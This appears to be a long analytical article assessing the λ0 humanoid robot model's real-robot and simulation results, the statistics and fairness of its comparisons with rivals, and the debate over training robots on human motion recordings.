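| StarVLA | 0/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 11/40 (27.5%) | 16–43% | 54.6% |
| Ψ0 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 4/40 (10.0%) | 4–23% | 31.8% |
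| GR00T N1.6 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 2/10 | 3/40 (7.5%) | 3–20% | 21.3% |

The *λ0* paper reports that λ0 beat its best rival, π0.5, by 22.5% on success and 25.8% on progress. These figures are percentage points, as Xu and colleagues correctly wrote in September. In relative terms, λ0 succeeded 56% more often.

The bottle task shows the clearest difference in how the models fail. π0.5's eight failed trials averaged 10 points, the score for approaching the bottle without grasping it. StarVLA and GR00T averaged 10 points across all ten trials. λ0's five failures averaged 58 points, slightly above the score for carrying the bottle to the bin but failing to open the lid. So the other models mostly seem to have failed at the grasp, while λ0 usually got much further.

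Even so, λ0 is far from reliable. If its four success rates are independent, the chance of it completing each task once without a failure is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.15

or about one in seven. The objects in these trials had also appeared in the robot demonstrations, so λ0 didn't have to cope with an unfamiliar bottle or chair.

### How certain is the lead?

The developers designed the trials well. For each task, they tested every model from the same ten starting positions, with the same objects, instructions and time limits. This prevented anyone from giving λ0 the easier positions, even by accident. The judges didn't know which model was controlling the robot. If anyone touched the robot, the object or the surroundings after the start, the trial couldn't count as a success.

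The main weakness is the small number of trials. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate which underlying success rates are compatible with a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the 40 trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The true success rate on these tasks could plausibly be just under half for λ0 and just over half for π0.5.

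Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is more useful. λ0 and π0.5 had 41 successes between them in 80 trials. If they were equally good, Fisher's exact test gives a 7.3% probability that one of them would get 25 or more of the 41 by chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5%. λ0 is probably better than π0.5 on these tasks, but the published totals don't quite establish it. The same test gives 0.3% for λ0 against StarVLA and much less for λ0 against each of the other two models.

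The developers could strengthen or weaken this result without running another trial. Fisher's test treats all 80 trials as unrelated, but λ0 and π0.5 started from the same 40 positions, which makes 40 pairs. A pair in which both models succeeded, or both failed, doesn't help to tell them apart. What matters is b, the number of positions where only λ0 succeeded, and c, the number where only π0.5 did. The totals fix the difference between them:

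b − c = 25 − 16 = 9

but not b and c themselves. McNemar's test compares b and c with the heads and tails from b + c tosses of a fair coin, and computes how often chance would give such an uneven split.

| Only π0.5 succeeded (c) | Only λ0 succeeded (b) | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 13 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 15 | 7.8% |
| 12 | 21 | 16% |

Given the scores on each task, c can't be higher than 12. If the two models' successes were unrelated, c would be about 6. It is probably lower, because some positions are likely to be hard for any model, such as when the bottle is almost out of reach. If c is 4 or less, λ0's lead is significant by the usual standard. The developers kept videos and logs of the trials, so publishing the 40 pairs of results should be easy.

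These calculations don't cover differences between training runs. Training involves a lot of randomness, so a second λ0 trained on the same data might score several trials higher or lower, as might a second π0.5. The *λ0* paper doesn't report repeated runs or whether the developers alternated between models during testing. If they tested one model per day, a change in the lighting or a worn joint could have affected one model more than another.

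### How fair the comparison is

λ0's developers adapted all four rivals to the robot themselves. They had little choice, because nobody publishes models for this exact combination of robot, hands and controller. But a team naturally knows its own model best and has more reason to tune it.

Every model in the comparison had to output SONIC's motion tokens along with finger commands. λ0 had been trained to do this for 100,000 updates before its first robot demonstration, while the other models probably had to learn it from the robot demonstrations alone. This head start is a benefit of HumanVerse, but some of the benefit may come from training with an unusual output format and not from anything λ0 learned about how people move and handle objects.

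The training settings may have held some rivals back too. *SIMPLE* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the simulation benchmark, reports raising π0.5's learning rate tenfold and its batch size from 32 to 128, because the simulated G1 differed greatly from the robots in π0.5's earlier training. λ0's developers used a batch size of 32, and π0.5 still came second, so it might have come closer to λ0 with more tuning. Ψ0's backbone was frozen, while λ0's continued to be trained. The developers list 50,000 training steps for StarVLA, the same as for λ0's final stage, but give no figure for the other three.

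The scores for GR00T and Ψ0 look surprisingly low next to other teams' results. Yue, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested rival models on a real G1 controlled by SONIC in *Being-M0.7*. The robot had to walk up to a table or tank and pick something up, once with a fishing net. GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 13 of 15 trials, π0.5 in 7 and Ψ0 in 3. GR00T tied for first in this test but came last in Alibaba's, with three successes in 40 trials. The tasks, hands and training data all differed, so both results could be right. But GR00T N1.6 can clearly learn to control a G1 through SONIC, and its score in Alibaba's test is weak evidence of how good it is in general.

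Ψ0 failed all ten chair trials in Alibaba's test. In simulation, Wei and colleagues found that it pushed an office chair far enough in all 30 trials. On a similar task in *HUMANO* (2026), another simulation benchmark for humanoids, it succeeded 88% of the time, more often than five other models. So large a drop suggests that the adaptation was part of the problem, even though pushing a chair a certain distance is easier than parking it neatly under a table, and simulated chairs may be easier to push than real ones.

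The unknown number of robot demonstrations also matters here, because earlier training on human recordings should help most when robot data are scarce. With only 20 demonstrations each, the other models would have had very little to learn from, but with 500, λ0's advantage from its earlier training might have almost disappeared. The *λ0* paper doesn't state outright that all five models trained on the same demonstrations, although this is the natural reading.

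None of the rivals had access to HumanVerse. This is fair for comparing finished systems, but it is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because λ0 also differs from the rivals in design and settings. StarVLA is the most informative rival because, like λ0, it combines a Qwen backbone with flow matching. Its backbone is twice as large, but it had no comparable training on human movement, and it completed 11 trials to λ0's 25. Training π0.5 on HumanVerse before giving it the robot demonstrations would be a cleaner test. When the developers removed the human data from λ0's own training, its success rate fell to 15%.

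### Results in simulation

λ0's developers also tested it in SIMPLE, where other teams can run their models under the same conditions. One program, MuJoCo, simulates the physics of a G1 and the objects around it, while another, Isaac Sim, renders realistic camera images. The benchmark has 60 tasks, and most comparisons use the same six, which involve picking things up, handing them over and carrying them between tables. Each task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 changes the background and adds distracting objects, Level 1 also changes materials and lighting, and Level 2 also moves the robot and the objects. With ten trials per task and level, a model gets 180 trials.

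λ0 succeeded in 162 of the 180, or 90.0%. StarVLA had 86.1%, Ψ0 85.6% and ACT 82.8%. The lead over StarVLA is seven trials, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. At Level 2, the hardest, λ0 was ahead by a single trial, with 52 successes out of 60.

ACT does well in SIMPLE even though it is a small imitation-learning model from 2023, with no large language model and no training on human video. Wei and colleagues attribute its good results to SIMPLE's demonstrations, which are cleaner than those from real robots, so a small model can learn from them efficiently. The standard procedure also trains a separate copy of each model for each task. A model can therefore do well in SIMPLE by learning one narrow task from about a hundred clean examples, without broad experience of how people move.

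Two teams have made the test harder by training one model for all the tasks. Shao, Chai and colleagues at Horizon Robotics (2026), in *Humanoid Loco-Manipulation With Discrete VLA Model*, trained each model jointly on 24 tasks and tested it on the usual six. They also introduced their own model, Holo-M. Yue and colleagues trained each model jointly on those six tasks. The table gives successes out of 180.

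| Model | Separate copy for each task | One model, 24 tasks (Shao and colleagues) | One model, six tasks (Yue and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo-M | 163 | 143 | Not tested |
| λ0 | 162 | Not tested | Not tested |
| StarVLA | 155 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ψ0 | 154 | 114 | 116 |
| ACT | 149 | 79 | Not tested |
| DreamZero | 118 | 38 | Not tested |
| π0.5 | 92 | 28 | 95 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 88 | Not tested | 61 |

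ACT's successes fell by almost half when it was trained on all the tasks at once, and Ψ0's fell by about a quarter. λ0's developers trained it separately for each task, so it's unclear how much training on all of them together would reduce its successes. This is a significant gap in the evidence because they present λ0 as a general foundation for humanoid control.

π0.5's row also shows how much a rival's score depends on who adapts it. Both teams trained a single π0.5 and tested it on the same six tasks, and one got 28 successes and the other 95. Part of the difference may come from the number of training tasks, and part from the fact that Shao and colleagues trained only π0.5's action head. That gap is much larger than any of the gaps between the top five models.

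Holo-M's result, from September 2026, is one trial better than λ0's, so λ0 wasn't clearly the best model on SIMPLE even when the October paper appeared. That paper took most of the rival models' scores from the public leaderboard as of 13 September, and it doesn't include Holo-M's. The one-trial difference doesn't make Holo-M the better model, and Holo-M may have had more training in the simulator, because its developers trained it on all 24 tasks before specialising it.

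λ0's weakest task was carrying an object from one table to another, with 23 successes out of 30. StarVLA and Holo-M each managed 25. One might expect HumanVerse to help most here, since it has so many recordings of people walking with things in their hands. One possible reason it didn't is that SIMPLE uses its own command format, with targets for the arms and hands plus four numbers for moving the base. λ0's practice in predicting whole-body motion tokens is less directly useful there than on the real G1.

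### Choosing the best configuration

According to an appendix to the *λ0* paper, the developers calculated the 90.0% using the best recorded configuration for each task, so the checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and settings varied between tasks. They warn that the numbers "should not be interpreted as a fixed-configuration comparison". Xu and colleagues published the same 90.0% in September without this warning.

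Choosing the best result tends to inflate a score because some of the variation between results is luck. Suppose two configurations both have a true success rate of 85% on a task. Over 30 trials, each measured rate typically misses the true one by about

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 30) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The better of two such results is on average 0.56 times this amount above the true rate, or 3.7 points. With five configurations, the best is about 7.6 points above it. λ0's lead over StarVLA is only 3.9 points, so picking the better of two equally good configurations for each task could produce nearly all of it.

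The developers could have avoided this problem by choosing a configuration on one set of trials and measuring its success on another. The appendix doesn't show whether they did, or how many configurations they tried. It is fairest to treat λ0's 90.0% as an upper estimate, and λ0 as one of several models with similar scores on SIMPLE.

### Does simulation predict real performance?

Wei and colleagues report that rankings in SIMPLE closely match those from earlier tests on real robots. The λ0 results only partly fit this. Among the five models, λ0 came first and GR00T N1.6 last both in simulation and on the real robot, but π0.5 and Ψ0 swapped places. Ψ0 had 154 successes to π0.5's 92 in simulation, and 4 to π0.5's 16 on the real robot. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the three rivals ranked in the opposite order on the real G1 from their order in SIMPLE.

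SIMPLE may suit Ψ0 particularly well. Songlin Wei is the first author of the papers on both, and the benchmark directly supports Ψ0's training software. On *HUMANO*'s ten object-handling tasks, Ψ0 succeeded 31.6% of the time and ACT 32.0%, while π0.5 and the newer GR00T N1.7 each reached 41.6%. A good score in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do in another, and even weaker evidence of how well it will do in a real kitchen.

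### Newer rivals and outside tests

GR00T N1.7 seems to be much stronger than the version λ0 was compared with. In *Predicting Body-Part Engagement for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), it scored 68.5% on eight SIMPLE tasks, close to Ψ0's 69.3%, whereas N1.6 had trailed Ψ0 by 37 points on the six core tasks. The tasks and training were different, so the new version may not be the only reason the gap narrowed, but a repeat of Alibaba's real-robot test should include N1.7.

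No outside group seems to have replicated λ0's results so far. Three papers from November 2026 use SIMPLE and could have included λ0: the one on body-part engagement, *Kimodo-Policy* (2026), and *Z-sight* (2026). All three compare their models with Ψ0 but not λ0, most likely because Alibaba hasn't released λ0's trained weights. The papers also use eight or 17 tasks instead of the usual six, so their scores can't be compared with λ0's 90.0%. In *Kimodo-Policy*, for example, Ψ0 scores 75.4%, ten points lower than on the six core tasks.

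## How much the human data contribute

λ0's lead over its rivals can't show how much the human data contributed, because the models differ in other ways too. Alibaba's developers therefore retrained λ0 itself with less human data, or with none. In a separate experiment, they tested it on objects that appeared only in human recordings.

The results are strong evidence that human data help, and fairly good evidence that more data help more, at least up to 500 hours. The evidence that human data extend the robot's skills to new objects is much weaker.

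### Training without the human data

The developers ran an ablation, an experiment that measures how much worse a system performs without some of its parts. They removed Stage I (hand movements from public datasets), Stage II (whole-body movements from HumanVerse), or both. Every version still trained on the same robot demonstrations.

| Human data used | Real-robot successes | Real-robot progress | Success in SIMPLE |
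|---|---|---|---|
| Stages I and II | 25/40 (62.5%) | 80.4% | 90.0% |
| Stage II only | 20/40 (50.0%) | 75.9% | 87.8% |
| Stage I only | 9/40 (22.5%) | 59.9% | 82.3% |
| None | 6/40 (15.0%) | 54.0% | 79.4% |

With 40 trials per version, some of these differences could be luck, so the next table gives the results of Fisher's exact test.

| Comparison | Successes | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
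| Removing Stage II, with Stage I in place | 25 to 9 | 0.06% |
| Removing Stage II, with Stage I already gone | 20 to 6 | 0.2% |
| Removing Stage I, with Stage II in place | 25 to 20 | 37% |
| Removing Stage I, with Stage II already gone | 9 to 6 | 57% |

Stage II clearly matters, since λ0 would have finished behind both π0.5 and StarVLA without it. Stage I probably helps a little, since every score in the first table is lower without it, but the trials don't establish this. Even if we pool the two Stage I comparisons, chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in five.

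Only Stage II trains the action expert, so the results don't show whether whole-body data are worth more than hand data. The developers could have made a fair comparison by training a version of Stage II on only the hand movements in HumanVerse. Without that test, we know that HumanVerse helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from recording the legs and back, which is its main difference from larger collections.

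Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, using robot arms with dexterous hands. They kept the robot data fixed and added the human data in layers. The robots succeeded in 50.0% of trials without human data, 52.5% with human video, 56.3% with arm movements added, and 65.0% with finger movements added as well. Each figure comes from 80 trials, so any single increase could be due to chance, but task progress followed the same pattern. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the recorded movements rather than the video. Nobody has published an equivalent test for λ0's leg and back movements.

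An OpenDriveLab experiment on the G1 gives some idea of which skills carry over from human data. Models trained only on human demonstrations completed the initial walking step of all four tasks in every trial. In a step of the cart task that needs precise handling, they succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 15% for models trained only on robot data and 60% for models trained on both. So human data can help with precise work even when they aren't enough to teach it, which fits λ0's approach of finishing with robot demonstrations.

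In simulation, human data made much less difference. λ0 still succeeded 79.4% of the time in SIMPLE without them, probably because the benchmark's clean robot demonstrations are nearly enough. The simulation figures are also less reliable. The developers didn't verify that they chose each version's weights and settings in the same way, and some of the scores don't fit the stated number of trials. For example, λ0 scored 88.0% at Level 0 without Stage I, which would be 52.8 successes out of 60.

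### Training with more human data

To measure the effect of the amount of human data, the developers repeated Stage II with between 5% and 100% of HumanVerse's training recordings. Each smaller set was part of the next larger one. Everything else stayed the same, including the weights from Stage I, the robot demonstrations, and the number of updates in each stage. A 0% version skipped Stage II.

| Share of HumanVerse | Approximate hours | Real-robot progress | Updates until lowest validation loss | Rise in loss by the end |
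|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 59.9% | – | – |
| 5% | 24 | 64.2% | 6,000 | 24.7% |
| 10% | 48 | 67.3% | 12,000 | 19.0% |
| 25% | 119 | 72.1% | 22,000 | 6–7% |
| 50% | 238 | 76.4% | 37,000 | At most 1.4% |
| 100% | 477 | 80.4% | 99,000 | At most 1.4% |

(The hours assume that the recordings held back for testing are of average length.)

Going from 5% to 100% takes log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings, so the average gain per doubling is

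(80.4 − 64.2) / 4.3 ≈ 3.8 points

Each doubling of the recordings adds the same gain, so each additional hour adds less. The first 24 hours added 4.3 points, while the last 240 added 4.0.

This experiment also helps separate the effect of the recordings from that of the extra training, which the ablation does not do. The 5% version had as many updates as the full version but scored only 4.3 points more than the version without Stage II. The other 16.2 points of the full version's gain came from having more recordings.

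The overall trend is much more certain than the steps between neighbouring scores. If the amount of data made no difference, the five scores from 5% to 100% would rise in order only once in 120 times. But a single trial that fails at the grasp instead of succeeding loses about 90 points, which lowers the average of 40 trials by more than 2. All five scores nevertheless lie within half a point of a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings of the data. The shared starting positions reduce the noise, but a line this smooth probably also involved some luck, and a repeat would likely be less even.

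### Validation loss and overfitting

The last two columns of the table concern validation loss, the model's error when it predicts movements in recordings it hasn't trained on. The developers measured it every 1,000 updates on two sets of such recordings, one chosen to represent the whole dataset and one with unusually complete body and hand data. The table gives the results for the representative set.

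With 5% of the data, the model overfitted: the loss fell for 6,000 updates and then rose for the remaining 94,000. The 5% set has only about 1,600 episodes, roughly two for each type of task, and the model goes over each one 20 times as often as with the full set. At first it learns things that apply elsewhere, such as leaning forward to reach a distant object. Later it starts to memorise details, such as one person's route around one kitchen, which make its predictions worse in other kitchens.

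Overfitting on the smaller datasets may have exaggerated the benefit of more data. The developers used the same method for every dataset size to choose which saved weights to use in the robot stage, but they don't describe it. If they always used the last ones, the models trained on small datasets started that stage worse than necessary, and stopping their training earlier might have narrowed the gap. Longer training might have helped the model trained on the full dataset, since its loss was still falling at update 99,000.

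Taking the lowest loss at each size, the developers fitted the formula

L = a + b ln D

where L is the loss, D is the share of the data, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of D adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to ln D, so it changes the loss by 0.69b. On the representative recordings, this was a reduction of 0.0009 per doubling, which makes b about −0.0013. The fit is close, with an R² of 0.987. (An R² of 1 would mean that the formula matches every point exactly.)

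The *λ0* paper limits this linear fit to the range it measured, which ends below 5,000 hours. It reports only one training run at each data size, so the variation between runs is unknown. Five points also give little indication of where the trend will bend.

The trend can't continue at the same rate indefinitely. The reported figures imply a loss of about 0.007 with the full dataset. If the loss kept falling by 0.0009 per doubling, it would reach zero after about eight more doublings, at roughly 110,000 hours. It can't reach zero, because people do the same thing in different ways, and even a perfect model couldn't tell from a picture which way someone is about to choose. At 3.8 points per doubling, λ0's progress score would reach its maximum of 100% at around 17,000 hours.

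### Results from larger collections

Other projects have tested much more human data, although mostly of hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human data, then on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as sorting cards and unscrewing bottle caps. As the hours of human data increased, average task completion rose from 30% to 71%, with no sign of levelling off. The study trained each model twice with different random seeds, which makes its result somewhat more reliable than λ0's.

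Their validation loss also followed a straight line, with an R² of 0.998:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D in hours, but that would make the loss negative above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. In those units, the loss falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested. Models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours overfitted, while λ0 barely did with about 240. The amount of data needed to prevent overfitting therefore depends on the model and on how long it trains.

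*EgoScale* is encouraging for Alibaba because it shows that human data can remain useful far beyond 500 hours. But the robot in its scaling test had a fixed base and torso, so the result doesn't show whether recordings of walking and bending would scale the same way. Zheng and colleagues also used human pretraining to raise a G1's success on two tasks by more than 30 points, but a separate controller handled its legs. Hand data may therefore provide much of the benefit at a lower cost for a humanoid that mostly stands at a table.

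*Open-HumanWAM*, the project with the 50,000-hour collection, tested where human data help most. Its researchers trained models on different amounts of human data and then on the same robot demonstrations. They tested the models on 50 simulated tabletop tasks, both in the scenes from the demonstrations and with new backgrounds and table surfaces.

| Test | Hours of human data | Score with the least data | Score with the most data | Gain per doubling |
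|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ0*, familiar objects | 24–477 | 64.2% | 80.4% | 3.8 points |
| Zheng and colleagues, five tasks | 1,000–20,000 | 30% | 71% | 9.5 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, familiar scenes | 100–10,000 | 71.2% | 80.0% | 1.3 points |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, new backgrounds | 100–10,000 | 25.2% | 58.1% | 5.0 points |

The scores measure different things, so the table doesn't show which dataset is best. But the two *Open-HumanWAM* rows can be compared with each other, and human data helped almost four times as much when the scene had changed. With a stronger model design and up to 50,000 hours, success in familiar scenes hardly changed, while success with new backgrounds rose from 49.1% to 73.2%. λ0's scaling test used only objects from the robot demonstrations, so it may have missed the conditions where more human data would help most.

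The variety of human data matters as well as the number of hours. In another *Open-HumanWAM* experiment, scores rose faster when larger datasets also covered more tasks and places than when they only added recordings of the same ones. λ0's developers kept the mix of activities and recording sessions similar at every size, so their test mostly measures the effect of more examples of the same activities. Another 500 hours in new places might add more than the 3.8 points expected from the trend. OpenDriveLab found some support for this on the G1. When throwing away rubbish in an unfamiliar place, the robot scored 57.5% without human demonstrations, 75.0% with 300 demonstrations from one or two locations, and 82.5% with 300 from three.

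Adding human data doesn't always help. In *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adding human data to an equal amount of robot data made the model worse at small scales and began to help only at about 1,000 hours. λ0 seems to benefit from much less, perhaps because its developers convert human movements into the robot's format and train on them separately. *UniWAM* mixes the two kinds of data and doesn't use human movements to train the part of the model that predicts actions.

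### Objects shown only in human demonstrations

The object test covered the same four tasks as the main trials, with two sets of objects, A and B. For example, A might include one bottle and B a different one. The developers recorded robot demonstrations with A only and human demonstrations with both, then compared three models on B.

| Model | Robot demonstrations | Human demonstrations | Progress with B |
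|---|---|---|---|
| λ0 | A | A and B | 55.8% |
| λ0, robot data only | A | None | 48.4% |
| π0.5 | A | A and B | 46.5% |

The evidence that human data help λ0 is promising but weak. The model made more progress with human data on all four tasks, by 7.4 points on average. If the data made no difference, all four scores would still improve about one time in 16. If this test also used ten trials per task, chance alone could explain a gap of 7.4 points.

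λ0's lead over π0.5 shows something different. π0.5 also trained on human demonstrations of B, so the gap of 9.3 points reflects differences between the models, possibly including λ0's earlier training on HumanVerse.

The benefit was also much smaller than with familiar objects, where λ0 scored 80.4% with all its human data and 54.0% with none, a gap of 26.4 points. This is only a rough comparison, because the models in the two tests had different final training. Still, the result is the opposite of the one in *Open-HumanWAM*, where human data helped most in unfamiliar conditions. One possible reason is that a new object requires a different grip, and λ0's human recordings capture grip least well.

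Progress of 55.8% probably means the robot usually failed to finish. In the main trials, models with 54% to 60% progress completed 6 to 16 of their 40 attempts.

The robot-only version lacked three things that λ0 had: recordings of a person handling the new bottle, human demonstrations of A, and earlier training on human data. The recordings are the most natural explanation for λ0's ability to handle the bottle, but either of the other two could have made it better at grasping in general, including objects that neither people nor robots had shown it. The *λ0* paper acknowledges this.

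Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *HumanScale* that general human video can help with new objects. Their pretrained model still worked well on a real robot when the objects changed, while a version without pretraining mostly failed. So λ0 might have gained its 7.4 points even if nobody had recorded a demonstration with B.

To measure how much the human demonstrations of B contribute, the developers could train another model exactly like λ0 but without them, then test it on B. If it scored close to 55.8%, the recordings of people handling the new objects would have added almost nothing. If it scored close to 48.4%, they would account for nearly all of the gain, and a company could teach its robots about a new product by filming someone using it.

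## Can human movement replace robot demonstrations?

The argument for collecting human data on the scale of HumanVerse depends on four claims:

1. Robot demonstrations are the bottleneck in training humanoids.
2. Recordings of people contain what the robot needs to learn.
3. Software can bridge the difference between a human body and a robot's.
4. The benefit keeps growing as people record more.

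If all four were true without qualification, developers could stop making robot demonstrations. λ0's design assumes only that they can make fewer, since its last training stage still uses them. To separate the two conclusions, let S(H, R) be a robot's score after training on H hours of human recordings and R robot demonstrations. Human data replace robot data if, for some affordable H,

S(H, 0) ≥ S(0, R)

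and they reduce the need for robot data if

S(H, r) ≥ S(0, R), with r smaller than R

Human movement has already replaced robot demonstrations for part of the problem. The controller SONIC learned to walk and balance by following human motion capture in simulation, without any teleoperated demonstrations. The part that involves cameras and objects remains, though some projects do without robot demonstrations there too. According to the survey in the *λ0* paper, EgoZero learns to handle objects from recordings made with smart glasses, and HumanEgo learns from short recordings of people. ZeroWBC generates whole-body movement from a single picture and an instruction. EMMA still uses robot demonstrations, but only from a stationary robot, and combines them with recordings of people moving around, so nobody has to teleoperate a moving robot.

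### Is robot data really the bottleneck?

Robot data are less scarce than they used to be. Unitree trained its UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 model on about 2,500 hours of robot data, five times the length of HumanVerse. A manufacturer can run many robots at once, and if customers start using them, the robots will produce data as they work. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), a blog post, ends with an invitation to companies that are scaling up data collection with robots in real use. If such data collection succeeds, the shortage may be temporary.

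One reply is that hours of data from different robots can't simply be added together. *GR00T N1* (2025), the paper on an early version of NVIDIA's humanoid model, describes the world's robot data as "data islands", because robots differ in their bodies, sensors, motors and methods of control. An hour of data from a wheeled robot using a gripper does little to teach a G1 to press a pedal with its foot. NVIDIA therefore arranged its training data as a pyramid, with a large amount of general data at the bottom and a small amount from the target robot at the top. λ0's three stages follow much the same plan.

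Another reply is that robot data lacks variety, even when there are many hours of it. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) added a limited number of human demonstrations to a small robot dataset. Performance nearly doubled in unfamiliar environments and fell slightly in familiar ones. They work for Scale, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result, but the result fits what OpenDriveLab found with the G1. The bottleneck claim therefore seems right about variety but increasingly doubtful about quantity.

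A more radical objection is that robots may not need demonstrations of each new task. A general-purpose model can direct a robot to use skills the robot already has. Researchers at Stanford used GPT-6 to do this with a G1. If the robot can already walk to an object, pick it up and press a bin's pedal, the model only has to put these skills in the right order to throw away a bottle.

Such a model could also make an unreliable skill more useful by trying again. λ0 disposed of the bottle in half of its trials. If a supervising model could recognise each failure, and the bottle were still within reach, a second attempt would raise the success rate to

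1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

But someone still has to create the skills, and a good plan doesn't help if the hand keeps missing the bottle. This approach reduces the number of skills that need human or robot demonstrations.

Simulation competes with human recordings more directly. The *λ0* paper mentions LEGS, which trains humanoid VLAs on computer-generated demonstrations with photorealistic backgrounds, and GRAIL, which generates interactions using 3D models of objects and knowledge learned by video models. Neither needs teleoperation for its training data. Even if robot demonstrations are the bottleneck, human recordings may not be the cheapest way around it, and Alibaba's developers didn't compare them with simulation.

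### The missing sense of touch

HumanVerse contains no touch data, and Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots can't learn to use their hands well from visual data alone. Brooks, a roboticist whose group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, was responding to companies such as Figure and Tesla, which had decided to train humanoids on video of people at work.

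Part of the argument is about how people use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 at each fingertip, and some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a person takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the same person tries this with numb fingertips, fumbles repeatedly, and takes four times as long.

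The other part is about machine learning. Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data, but Brooks points out that engineers had already worked out how to represent those data. For example, speech systems usually split sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a human listener needs. No comparable technology exists for recording touch, storing it and playing it back, so it isn't clear what data a network should learn dexterity from.

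But many useful tasks don't require much dexterity. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates that current robots learn tasks with a precision of one to three centimetres. Holson considers this enough for folding towels, which a robot can do by opening and closing its hands. Pushing a chair or carrying a box should also be possible without touch, but lighting a match or buttoning a shirt probably requires it.

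Teleoperation also has this problem. Holson's complaints about the lack of touch, force feedback and fine finger control refer to robot demonstrations. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that teleoperators often work without force feedback and struggle to match human speed and dexterity. λ0's 44 input numbers include no touch readings at any stage. If touch is essential, more robot demonstrations without touch data won't solve the problem either.

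However, the lack of touch is probably a bigger problem for human recordings than for robot demonstrations. People adjust their grip to what they feel, so a recording may show fingers tightening around a slipping bottle for no visible reason. A teleoperator without force feedback has to rely on sight, for example by checking that the bottle rises with the hand. The operator's demonstration is slower, but it shows how to do the task without touch, as the robot must.

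This suggests that a robot can learn where to go and how to position its body from human recordings, and how to grip from robot data. Physical Intelligence's researchers took roughly this approach in their work on human video. They found it hard to estimate how far a person's hand was open, so they left this out and let the model learn from robot data alone when to close the gripper. OpenDriveLab's results also support this, since its G1 learned from human data to walk up to objects but was poor at precise handling.

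Developers could also add touch later. Uni-VLaT, a project cited in *EgoLoAF* (2026), adapts humanoid VLAs to use touch from the whole body. Brooks describes a device from MIT with a robot hand attached to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. As the person works, the robot hand copies their finger movements and its sensors record what it touches. This is less convenient than ordinary human recording, but it captures contact with the robot's own fingers and doesn't require the rest of the robot.

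Brooks also questions whether a robot should learn to go directly from its current sensor readings to its next action. People seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. λ0 predicts one second of movement from one picture, so the criticism applies to it wherever its training data come from.

### Can software bridge the difference between bodies?

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued more broadly against substitutes for robot data in the essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025). A spork combines a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either. Levine uses the word for simulation, human video, and hand-held grippers that let people record demonstrations without a robot.

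Researchers have to decide how each of these substitutes corresponds to the real robot. The model can then learn only from behaviour that the robot can do, that the substitute can show, and that the model treats as equivalent in both. Levine argues that the last condition gets harder to meet as models improve. A weak model may treat a drawn robot arm like a real one, but a stronger model may distinguish the two and learn different behaviour for each.

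Researchers can try to hide the difference, but this also hides information that the model could use. Levine therefore recommends using substitutes to supplement real robot data, not to replace it.

λ0 does this, so the essay is an objection to replacing robot demonstrations and not to λ0's overall design. The drawn robot arms are a clear example of hiding the difference between human and robot data. But λ0 also has separate input and output layers for the two, which let it treat them differently where necessary. A reader replied under Levine's essay that human data should suit robots with dexterous hands better than gripper data do, because a human hand is more like a robot hand than a gripper is.

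#### Physical Intelligence's experiment

In December 2025, Kareer, Pertsch, Levine and others at Physical Intelligence published experiments on this question in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks. They treated people as one more type of robot, using the position of the hands as the action, and didn't draw robot arms over the human ones or correct the movements in simulation. They trained π0.5 on an equal mix of these recordings and robot data from similar tasks.

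In each task, the human data showed something missing from the robot data. For example, the robot data for the egg task showed how to put eggs in a carton, but only the human data showed how to sort them by colour.

| Task | Shown only in the human data | Robot data alone | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
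| Clear a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

(The figures for eggs are sorting accuracy. A model that places eggs at random gets about half of them right.)

The researchers then repeated the experiment with versions of the model that had trained on less varied robot data. Adding human data didn't help versions with no earlier robot training or with only a quarter of the full variety. It clearly helped with three quarters of the variety, and helped even more when the earlier training also included other types of robot.

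Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human and robot images began to overlap as the variety of robot training increased. This conflicts with Levine's argument, which implies that a better model should separate human and robot data more sharply. The evidence for the overlap is a two-dimensional map of much more complex data, which can distort distances, so it warrants some caution.

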